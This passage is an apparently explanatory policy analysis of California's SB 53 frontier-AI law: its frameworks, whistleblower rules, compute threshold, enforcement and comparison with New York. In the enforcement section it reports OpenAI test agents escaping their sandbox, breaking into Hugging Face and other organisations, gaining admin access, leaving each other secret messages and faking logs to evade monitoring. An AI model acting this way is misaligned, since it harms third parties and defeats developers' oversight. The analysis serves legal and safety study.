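A "substantially modified" version of the model needs its own report, but Alder decides which modifications are substantial and explains how in its framework. A company that sets a high threshold could release a series of updates without reporting on any of them.

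The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk. It bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban covers a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that reports a test it never ran now risks a penalty under the law.

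After release, Alder must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days of discovering them.

### What an employee can report

Suppose one of Alder's biologists learns that managers cut short a test that Alder committed to in its framework. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A biologist with such a job may report the shortened test to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, and Alder may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report.

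If the biologist loses their job and sues, they must show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. Alder must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

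SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees who report that a large developer has broken its own safety framework, because the law makes such a breach illegal. It was previously doubtful whether these reports were protected. Many whistleblower laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, noted that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without violating any existing law.

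SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover leaks to the press, such as those that revealed OpenAI had rushed its tests of GPT-4o. They also exclude staff in jobs unrelated to safety, who must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### Which of the five demands does it make?

SB 53 makes two of the five possible demands on developers mandatory. For the other three, it mainly requires large developers to disclose what they choose to do.

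| Demand | What SB 53 requires of a large developer | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | A framework on ten subjects, and a report on each new frontier model | How much detail to give |
| Follow the policy | Compliance, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation | What to promise |
| Run specified tests | No particular test | Which tests to run, for how long, and what result would be worrying |
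| Let outsiders test | A description of its approach, and disclosure of outsiders' part in assessing each model | Whether to invite anyone |
| Hold back a model that fails | Nothing beyond the company's own promises | Where to set the limit, and whether to have one |

It is unclear whether the law requires any testing. The framework must cover how a company assesses dangerous abilities and applies safeguards based on the results, which seems to assume that the company makes some assessment. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in an analysis written just before the legislature passed the bill, described the duty as explaining "whether and how" developers assess and manage catastrophic risks. The word "whether" suggests that a company could comply by admitting that it does very little. Even if the law does require an assessment, a single inexpensive set of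 questions might count as one.

It is clearer that SB 53 sets no safety standard. Suppose Alder finds that its model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen, and its framework allows the release of such a model if Alder monitors its use. Alder reports the finding accurately, sets up the monitoring and releases the model. It has not violated SB 53, although a victim might still sue under ordinary liability law. The same release would have been illegal if the framework had promised to withhold such a model.

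The legislature chose this approach deliberately. It stated in the Act that it intended to increase transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Anthropic endorsed the bill and praised it for preserving flexibility in how developers carry out their safety measures.

### A precise promise creates more ways to break the law

Because SB 53 enforces the framework a company has written, a careful company may expose itself to more penalties than a careless one. Suppose Alder has a rival, Birch, another large developer with an equally capable model. Alder's framework is detailed and Birch's is vague. When a third company announces a launch, both cut their testing short in the same way.

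| Subject | Alder's framework | Birch's framework | What both companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology tests | Two weeks, including a trial with human participants | Tests that Birch considers appropriate | Three days of written questions |
| Outside testing | Three weeks of access for at least one evaluator | Access when Birch considers it useful | No outside testing |
| Release decision | Written approval from a safety committee | Management considers the results | The chief executive decides alone after reading the results |

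Alder has broken three promises. If a court treated each as a separate violation, Alder could owe up to $3 million, though the law doesn't specify how to count violations. Alder's transparency report must also summarize what it did to fulfil its framework. An honest report would reveal the breach, and a misleading one would be a further violation. Birch has probably broken no promises, so it can describe its three days of questions without revealing a breach.

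In the five-lab example, a modest expected penalty kept other labs from following the first defector. SB 53 may protect the testing norm in the same way among labs whose frameworks contain firm promises. But deterring a company with no reputation to lose takes a much larger penalty, and if that company's framework promises nothing definite, its expected penalty for skipping tests is close to zero.

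The law limits how vague a framework can be. Large developers must publish a "compliant" document, so the Attorney General could sue a company whose framework repeats the ten subjects without describing how it approaches them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, lists how much detail is enough among the choices California must still make as it implements the law. A detailed framework can also help a company attract researchers and cautious customers, which may be a stronger incentive than the risk of a $1 million penalty for a company that takes in more than $500 million a year.

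The leading developers' recent frameworks describe tests more fully and make weaker promises to stop, which is consistent with this incentive. A fuller description helps satisfy the law, while a firm promise to stop creates a duty that the state can enforce. But competition could explain the weaker promises just as well, and there is no direct evidence that SB 53 caused the change.

### What stops a company from rewriting its framework?

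A company can also avoid breaking a promise in its framework by removing it first. SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The company can make the change without getting the state's permission or giving advance notice. The law sets no standard for the justification, so Alder could apparently write that it shortened its biology tests because its competitors' tests were shorter. The framework must still cover all ten subjects, and Alder may not lie about its reasons if they concern its management of catastrophic risk.

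The 30-day publication window leaves unclear which version of a framework applies before a change is published. Suppose Alder drops its two-week biology test on June 1, releases a model on June 2 after three days of testing, and publishes the new framework on June 30, within the deadline. The Attorney General could argue that on June 2 Alder still had to comply with the version on its website, and Alder could reply that it was following its current framework. A cautious company would avoid this dispute by publishing the change before the release.

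The main restraint is therefore publicity. Employees, customers and reporters can see what the company removed and why, which may be enough to deter a company that cares about its reputation. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The law would not have prevented this, since Anthropic published its new policy and its reasons.

A company whose framework has a competitor clause may not need to change the framework to lower its safeguards, because it is still following the framework if it meets the clause's conditions. The state can use SB 53 to enforce definite conditions, such as those in OpenAI's clause, but it would be much harder to prove that Google had broken its more loosely worded clause.

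It is also unclear which of a company's documents count as its framework under SB 53. Anthropic published a compliance framework for the law in December 2025, although it already had its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company could put modest promises in its compliance framework and more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy, then argue that the law covers only the first. The Act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, which is broad enough for the Attorney General to argue that both documents count.

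### Which duties stop at the compute threshold?

Many of the most capable models may fall below SB 53's compute threshold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the training of the company's models. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that Anthropic had since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts.

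SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. A frontier developer is a company that "has trained" at least one frontier model, or has begun to, and the definition sets no time limit. Another LessWrong user guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models were above the threshold and some of its Opus models were below it. One model above the threshold is enough to make the company a frontier developer, but several of the duties apply only to models above it.

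| Duty | Does it cover a frontier developer's models below the line? |
|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework (large developers) | No, the framework only has to cover models above the line |
| Publish a transparency report | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use (large developers) | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, though the law encourages it |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | Probably not, because the definition of catastrophic risk refers to frontier models |
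| Protect whistleblowers | Yes, for catastrophic risks from any of its general-purpose models |

Suppose Alder releases its 1.2 × 10^26 model and then finds a more efficient way to train. Its next model uses only 8 × 10^25 operations but is better at biology and hacking. Alder could release this stronger model without a transparency report, even though it had to publish one for the weaker model. If Alder's framework voluntarily covers smaller models, it is unclear whether the state could enforce those commitments. A company whose models all fall below the compute threshold has no duties under SB 53, however capable the models are.

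SB 53 therefore did not require Anthropic to publish system cards for models below the threshold. Any it did publish are evidence that the voluntary norm persists, whereas cards for models above the threshold may show only that the company is obeying the law.

Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of card they are looking at, and the LessWrong users were guessing even about some of the most widely discussed models. The transparency report doesn't have to state how much computing power the developer used, so a journalist who finds no report can't tell whether the company broke the law or the model was exempt.

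The committee had expected the threshold to become outdated because, according to its analysis, companies may need less computing power to build a model capable of catastrophic harm as training becomes more efficient. The law therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

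A compute threshold has a practical advantage, since a company can work out before training whether its model will exceed it. If the law covered only models with dangerous abilities, a company might have to test its model to learn whether the law applied. A lower threshold would keep this advantage and cover more models. The European Union uses 10^25 operations as its default threshold for models that pose systemic risk, and Anthropic proposed the same figure for American rules in June 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*.

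### How SB 1047 became SB 53

California came close to adopting a much stricter law in 2024. SB 1047, also by SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The committee's analysis of SB 53 summarizes what SB 1047 would have required.

SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols, including cybersecurity measures and the ability to shut the whole system down, before training a covered model. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, keep the results, and make reasonable efforts to put safeguards in place. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance, and a new state board would have helped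 set auditing standards.

In cases of actual harm or imminent danger to the public, penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offenses. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would be $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for a repeat offense.

SB 1047 would have required companies to assess their models before release and undergo an outside check of compliance, and it would have limited what they could release. It did not list particular tests, and courts and regulators would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant.

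Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which the committee quotes, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, and that it was not based on empirical analysis of how AI systems were developing. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted".

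The objection about smaller models applies equally to SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers, so a badly placed threshold burdens harmless models less, but the law does just as little about dangerous models below that threshold.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned the California report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published it in June 2025 and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It recommended that companies disclose their models' risks and how they reduce them. It cited the tobacco industry as a warning of what can happen without disclosure, because the industry had concealed its knowledge that smoking causes cancer. The group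 also supported third-party assessments, incident reporting and broader protection for whistleblowers.

SB 53 follows much of this advice, but it divides frontier developers into two tiers by revenue. The report cautioned against general thresholds based on company size because small companies can build influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The committee's analysis says the tiers are meant to place heavier duties on developers with more resources while holding every frontier developer to basic ones. Business groups seeking changes to the bill quoted the report's warning in a joint letter and argued that the bill should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size.

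Lawmakers also removed most of the bill's means of verification before it passed. An earlier version required yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own protocols. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that these would start only in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. By September 2025, lawmakers had dropped the audits and made other changes in response to opponents' concerns.

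| Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|
| Yearly independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Maximum penalty of $10 million | Maximum penalty of $1 million |
| Large developers defined by revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Some models below the compute threshold covered | Only models above it |
| Attorney General could adjust which developers the law covers | Department of Technology can only make recommendations |
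| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Protection only for certain employees |
| Public disclosure of assessments of risk from internal use | Confidential summaries for the state |

The change for contractors affects testing because outside red-teamers and auditors are often contractors. Under the final law, an outside tester who discovers that a company misreported the results lacks the special protection an employee in a similar job would have.

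Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. In the same letter, the business groups called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before facing a penalty, but the final law doesn't include that grace period.

In a letter quoted by the committee, Anthropic supported the bill, warning that without it, competition could give developers "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Anthropic also acknowledged that the bill would formalize what it and several rivals already did. The law would therefore require little new from Anthropic while binding less careful competitors, which doesn't make its argument wrong but helps explain why a leading developer could support SB 53. *Toward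 a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found the same pattern elsewhere, with the strictest bills failing and modest ones that mirrored industry practice becoming law.

Anthropic and Newsom have since called for more than SB 53 requires. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that transparency alone was no longer enough. On November 18, Newsom released recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

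## Has SB 53 been enforced, and what has it missed?

As far as is publicly known, California had not imposed a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The state can collect a penalty only by suing, and a lawsuit would be hard to keep secret. Two events in the law's first year might have led to a penalty. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test. California sued OpenAI over the break-in, but the title page of its complaint cites laws much older than SB 53.

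### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework imposes extra duties at that level, and The Midas Project, which had earlier graded companies on their Seoul promises, said OpenAI had neglected one of them.

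According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the disputed passage requires special safeguards for models with High hacking ability, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

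OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, a model needed the safeguards only if it had both High hacking ability and long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card it published with the model.

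The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No lawsuit or penalty over the release is publicly known. The office may have found no violation, decided the case was too weak to bring, or never investigated, so the lack of known action doesn't show that OpenAI complied.

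### Who decides what a framework means?

If the dispute had reached court, a judge would have had to interpret a text that OpenAI wrote for itself. In contract cases, California courts can resolve an ambiguity against the party that drafted the text. But courts also tend to give a narrow reading to laws that impose penalties, so that people have fair warning of what is illegal. It is unclear which approach a judge would take to a safety framework. If the judge read it narrowly, a company could benefit from its own unclear drafting.

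It would also matter when OpenAI limited the safeguards to models with long-range autonomy. If the framework had always included that limit, OpenAI did not break it by releasing a model without that ability. If the system card added the limit, the state could argue that OpenAI had materially changed its framework, and the two sides could then dispute which version applied on the day of the release.

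Even if both sides agreed on the meaning, the state would need evidence about the model. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The state would therefore struggle to prove that the model had this ability. It could more easily prove that OpenAI had not followed its own procedure for judging the ability, because the company's records would show what its staff did.

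The dispute shows one benefit of making frameworks binding. The Midas Project built its accusation by comparing two public documents, and a breach that would once have been only a broken promise could now be illegal. But the comparison was possible only because OpenAI's framework was fairly specific. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

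The Midas Project could not sue for penalties itself, because only the Attorney General can do so under SB 53. The accusation was about safeguards, not missing tests. OpenAI said the model had completed its full testing process.

### The Hugging Face breach

The July incident began with a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the open internet, and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them pass the test. OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

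Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. They accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and said its other customer-facing models, datasets and applications were unaffected. OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

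OpenAI published its own account of the incident and let in investigators from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research. The investigators covered only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. They also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded. Their report therefore gives a much fuller account of the agents' behavior than of any mistakes by OpenAI's managers.

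### Why OpenAI did not have to report the breach

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | How the July breach compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury | No reported death or injury |
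| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | No reported harm near the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no reported death or injury |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

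The first three clearly exclude a hack that hurts nobody and causes limited damage, but the fourth is harder to rule out. According to Mission Local, the agents left each other secret messages inside OpenAI's systems and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to avoid monitoring.

SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking, so the exclusion does not clearly apply, although KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. The stronger argument against a duty to report is that the law also requires the deception to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, and here Hugging Face stopped the attack and the damage was limited. But agents that can attack one company for days without their developer noticing might do the same to a hospital or a power grid.

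Snow did not say which condition the office thought was missing. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This limit is sensible, since officials could not usefully review every minor security fault at every developer. But a rule that usually requires reporting only after an injury gives the state little chance to learn from near misses.

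Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met the reporting thresholds when the law passed, and that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her second remark suggests that even the legislators responsible for the subject could not tell whether the law was working, though she did not accuse any company of a violation.

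After the breach became public, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed more cases in which their models had acted without authorization, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. If it had, the reports would have gone to the state, not to the public. From 2027, the office must publish an annual anonymized summary of incidents. California already requires companies to disclose when hackers breach their data, but KQED notes that there is no similar public disclosure rule for AI developers whose models hack others.

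Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. This is plausible because the bill's reporting rule did not require an injury. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request. It is less certain that the bill would have prevented the breach. Calvin argued that its audits and other duties could have helped, but an auditor might have checked OpenAI's written procedures without finding the flaw in its sandbox.

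SB 53 also lets each company decide how to run tests safely. The Hugging Face breach happened during the kind of test that the industry norm encourages. A law that required more hacking tests but not secure places to run them could make similar accidents more likely.

### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It does not cite SB 53.

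SB 53 could still be relevant, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under California's Unfair Competition Law if it violates another statute. LawAI, a research institute, expects the state to use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce AB 2013, a training-data disclosure law that has no enforcement provision of its own. But press reports on the remedies Bonta is seeking from OpenAI don't mention SB 53's penalties.

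Bonta's main claim is that OpenAI misled the public about its testing. OpenAI had said that it tested experimental models under strict control, with constant oversight and in secure sandboxes. According to Bonta, it knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued experiments despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. The complaint's introduction doesn't name the policies. If they are part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, breaching them could also violate that law. OpenAI might argue that they were internal rules outside the framework.

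The complaint covers much more than Hugging Face. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's summary. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists cases involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. In another case, agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI. OpenAI has also warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems. The state says that some of those agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

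OpenAI may have had reasons for disclosing fewer incidents, such as leaving out minor ones, and the case could reveal those reasons. The state learned the larger number through its own investigation. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30 and complains that the company answered mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. He also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, and the surrender of profits from the alleged violations.

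OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. In a statement reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office. His complaint has some force, because Anthropic and Meta have also had incidents. But it does not answer the claim of deception, because a company can mislead people about how it handles a problem that its rivals share.

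There were no reports by early December of a court ruling on any of these claims. Bonta was still arguing in a November 22 newsletter that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Other states had reacted months earlier. In August, 15 of them demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Their letter, on the Iowa Attorney General's letterhead (2026), faulted the company for not confirming that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. Alabama then subpoenaed the company, as its Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

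Private groups have also sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other organizations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, the owner of xAI, as defendants. It is dated four days before Bonta's lawsuit and argues that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm. A public interest law nonprofit separately sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs who use the Unfair Competition Law must show that the practice cost them money or property.

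### How older laws can turn a promise or a norm into a duty

No general law required OpenAI to promise secure sandboxes, but once it did so publicly, the law on deception gave the state a way to enforce that promise. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta generally needs to show that a statement was likely to deceive the public, not that OpenAI intended to deceive. SB 53's own ban on false statements is narrower and has a good-faith exception.

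Deception law also applies regardless of how much computing power a company used to train its model. If a developer claims it ran biology tests for three weeks on a model below SB 53's threshold, but ran them for only three days, the state could still sue. But a company that promises nothing specific is hard to accuse of deception, and courts usually treat phrases such as "we take safety seriously" as too vague to enforce. SB 53's disclosure duties make it harder for the largest developers to stay silent, so the two laws work better together.

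Public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, such as polluting a river, whether or not a promise was made. Bonta's theory is that OpenAI's experiments endanger anyone who relies on computers connected to the internet. If a court agrees, it could order OpenAI to remove the danger, perhaps by securing its sandboxes and monitoring its agents more closely.

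Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance extends beyond traditional cases like pollution. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. In 2021, Oklahoma's supreme court rejected a nuisance claim against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioid painkillers. OpenAI could argue that its experiments are even further from a traditional nuisance, and that its new safeguards have already removed the danger. Bonta would probably respond that agents have escaped more than 80 times, so a court shouldn't rely on the company's word.

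Someone harmed by a careless company usually sues for negligence. They must show that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused the harm. Industry norms help a court decide what counts as reasonable. If most frontier developers test their models for hacking ability before release, a victim can use that practice as evidence that a company that skipped the tests was careless.

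But a company can follow the norm and still be held liable. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugboats that lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed weather reports that would have led them to seek shelter. Few tug operators supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand nevertheless held the owners liable, writing that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

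Applied to AI, the same reasoning means that developers could not make careless testing lawful by all doing it together. In a later case, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the expected harm from leaving it out. A company is careless under this approach if

*cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm*

If testing costs 4, as in the five-lab example, and reduces the chance of a loss of 1,000 by one percentage point, its expected benefit is 10. A lab that skips testing is then careless even if the other four skip it too. With a real model, experts would argue over both the reduction in risk and the size of the loss. OpenAI's point that every major lab faces the same problem might help it argue that no better precautions were available. But if a cheap check would have revealed the hole in its sandbox, it would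 be a weak defense that its rivals hadn't run that check either.

Negligence law also applies only after somebody has suffered harm, so it can't help if a company skips its biology tests and nothing happens. Even after an attack, the victims have to show that a proper test would have prevented it. Bonta's title page does not mention negligence, though his argument that the attack was foreseeable would fit such a claim.

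Florida has combined all three approaches in a lawsuit about ChatGPT's effects on its users. Its ten counts include four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence and one for public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* explains that the state wants the court to find that OpenAI breached its duty of care to consumers. Combining the theories means the state could win on one if another fails. But developers can't know in advance what these laws require. A court may take years to decide what counted as reasonable testing in 2026, and by then the models and the tests will have changed.

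### Would SB 53's penalties deter a large developer?

To deter a company with no reputation at stake, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain from the violation. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, about $75,000 a minute, OpenAI took in $1 million about every 13 minutes. It took in $10 million, the maximum penalty in an earlier version of the bill, in a little over two hours.

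Suppose OpenAI could raise its revenue for one week by 1%, or about $7.6 million, by skipping a week of tests, with no extra costs. If it had a one in four chance of paying a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty would be $250,000, about a thirtieth of the gain. At the same odds, the state would have to pursue 31 violations at once for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. These figures are invented, and real costs would reduce the gain, but the gap is large enough that the gain would still exceed the expected penalty under quite different assumptions.

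The penalty would be a greater burden on a smaller company. A developer that barely qualifies as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $1 million about every 17.5 hours.

The total penalty could depend more on the number of violations than on the maximum for each one. SB 53 bases penalties on severity, but doesn't specify whether a skipped test is one violation or one for every day the model is on sale. The Unfair Competition Law has a far lower maximum per violation, but its penalties can become much larger if a court counts each misleading message separately. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

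The examples below use the legal maximums. The last three rows assume particular ways of counting violations, which a court might reject.

| Example | Maximum penalty | Time in which OpenAI takes in that amount |
|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| An SB 53 violation on each of 30 days | $30 million | 6.6 hours |
| 80 violations of the Unfair Competition Law by each of two defendants | $400,000 | 5 minutes |
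| 100,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law by each of two defendants | $500 million | 4.6 days |

Court orders could deter OpenAI more than most of these sums. If a judge barred the company from running certain experiments until it secured its sandboxes, the delay could cost it far more than $1 million, and violating the order could bring further sanctions. If a judge ordered OpenAI to surrender its profits from a violation, the amount would rise with the gain, unlike a fixed fine. But Bonta would have to connect those profits to the alleged misconduct, which may be difficult because OpenAI was not selling the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face.

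A lawsuit can also make future violations easier to detect. Bonta can demand internal messages and test records, and ask staff to testify under oath about when they first saw signs of trouble. METR and Redwood did not have these powers. If other developers expect their messages to come out in court, their managers may be more reluctant to approve a shortened test.

Reputation seems to have influenced OpenAI sooner than any penalty. Within about six weeks of announcing the breach, it had paused some training, strengthened its safeguards and published reports. It also asked California to add rules to SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). State investigations had begun by then, so fear of legal trouble may have contributed, but a $1 million fine can't explain much of that effort.

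Reputation, however, restrains developers only when people find out what they did. Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on July 16, five days before OpenAI announced its part in it. If a developer shortens a biology test, there is no outside victim to notice and disclose it.

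## Do New York, Illinois and the European Union require more?

New York and Illinois have copied most of SB 53 and added faster incident reports, a register of large developers and, in Illinois, a yearly outside audit. Neither state requires a company to run a particular test. The European Union goes further by requiring any developer that sells one of the most powerful models there to evaluate it for dangerous abilities, regardless of the developer's own policy. But most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which companies can decline to sign.

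### New York's RAISE Act

The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Hochul signed it that December, she complained of "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with lawmakers to change the bill, and the amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced its whole text and removed the ban.

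The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier model and $500 million in yearly revenue for a large developer. Large developers must publish a framework on the same ten subjects, follow it, and summarize their risk assessments by the day they release a model. The wording differs slightly from California's, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks and reports identical. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording could make it easier to sue a company whose framework promises only the tests it considers appropriate.

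New York goes beyond California in four main ways:

- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred. California generally allows 15 days.
- The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for each later one.
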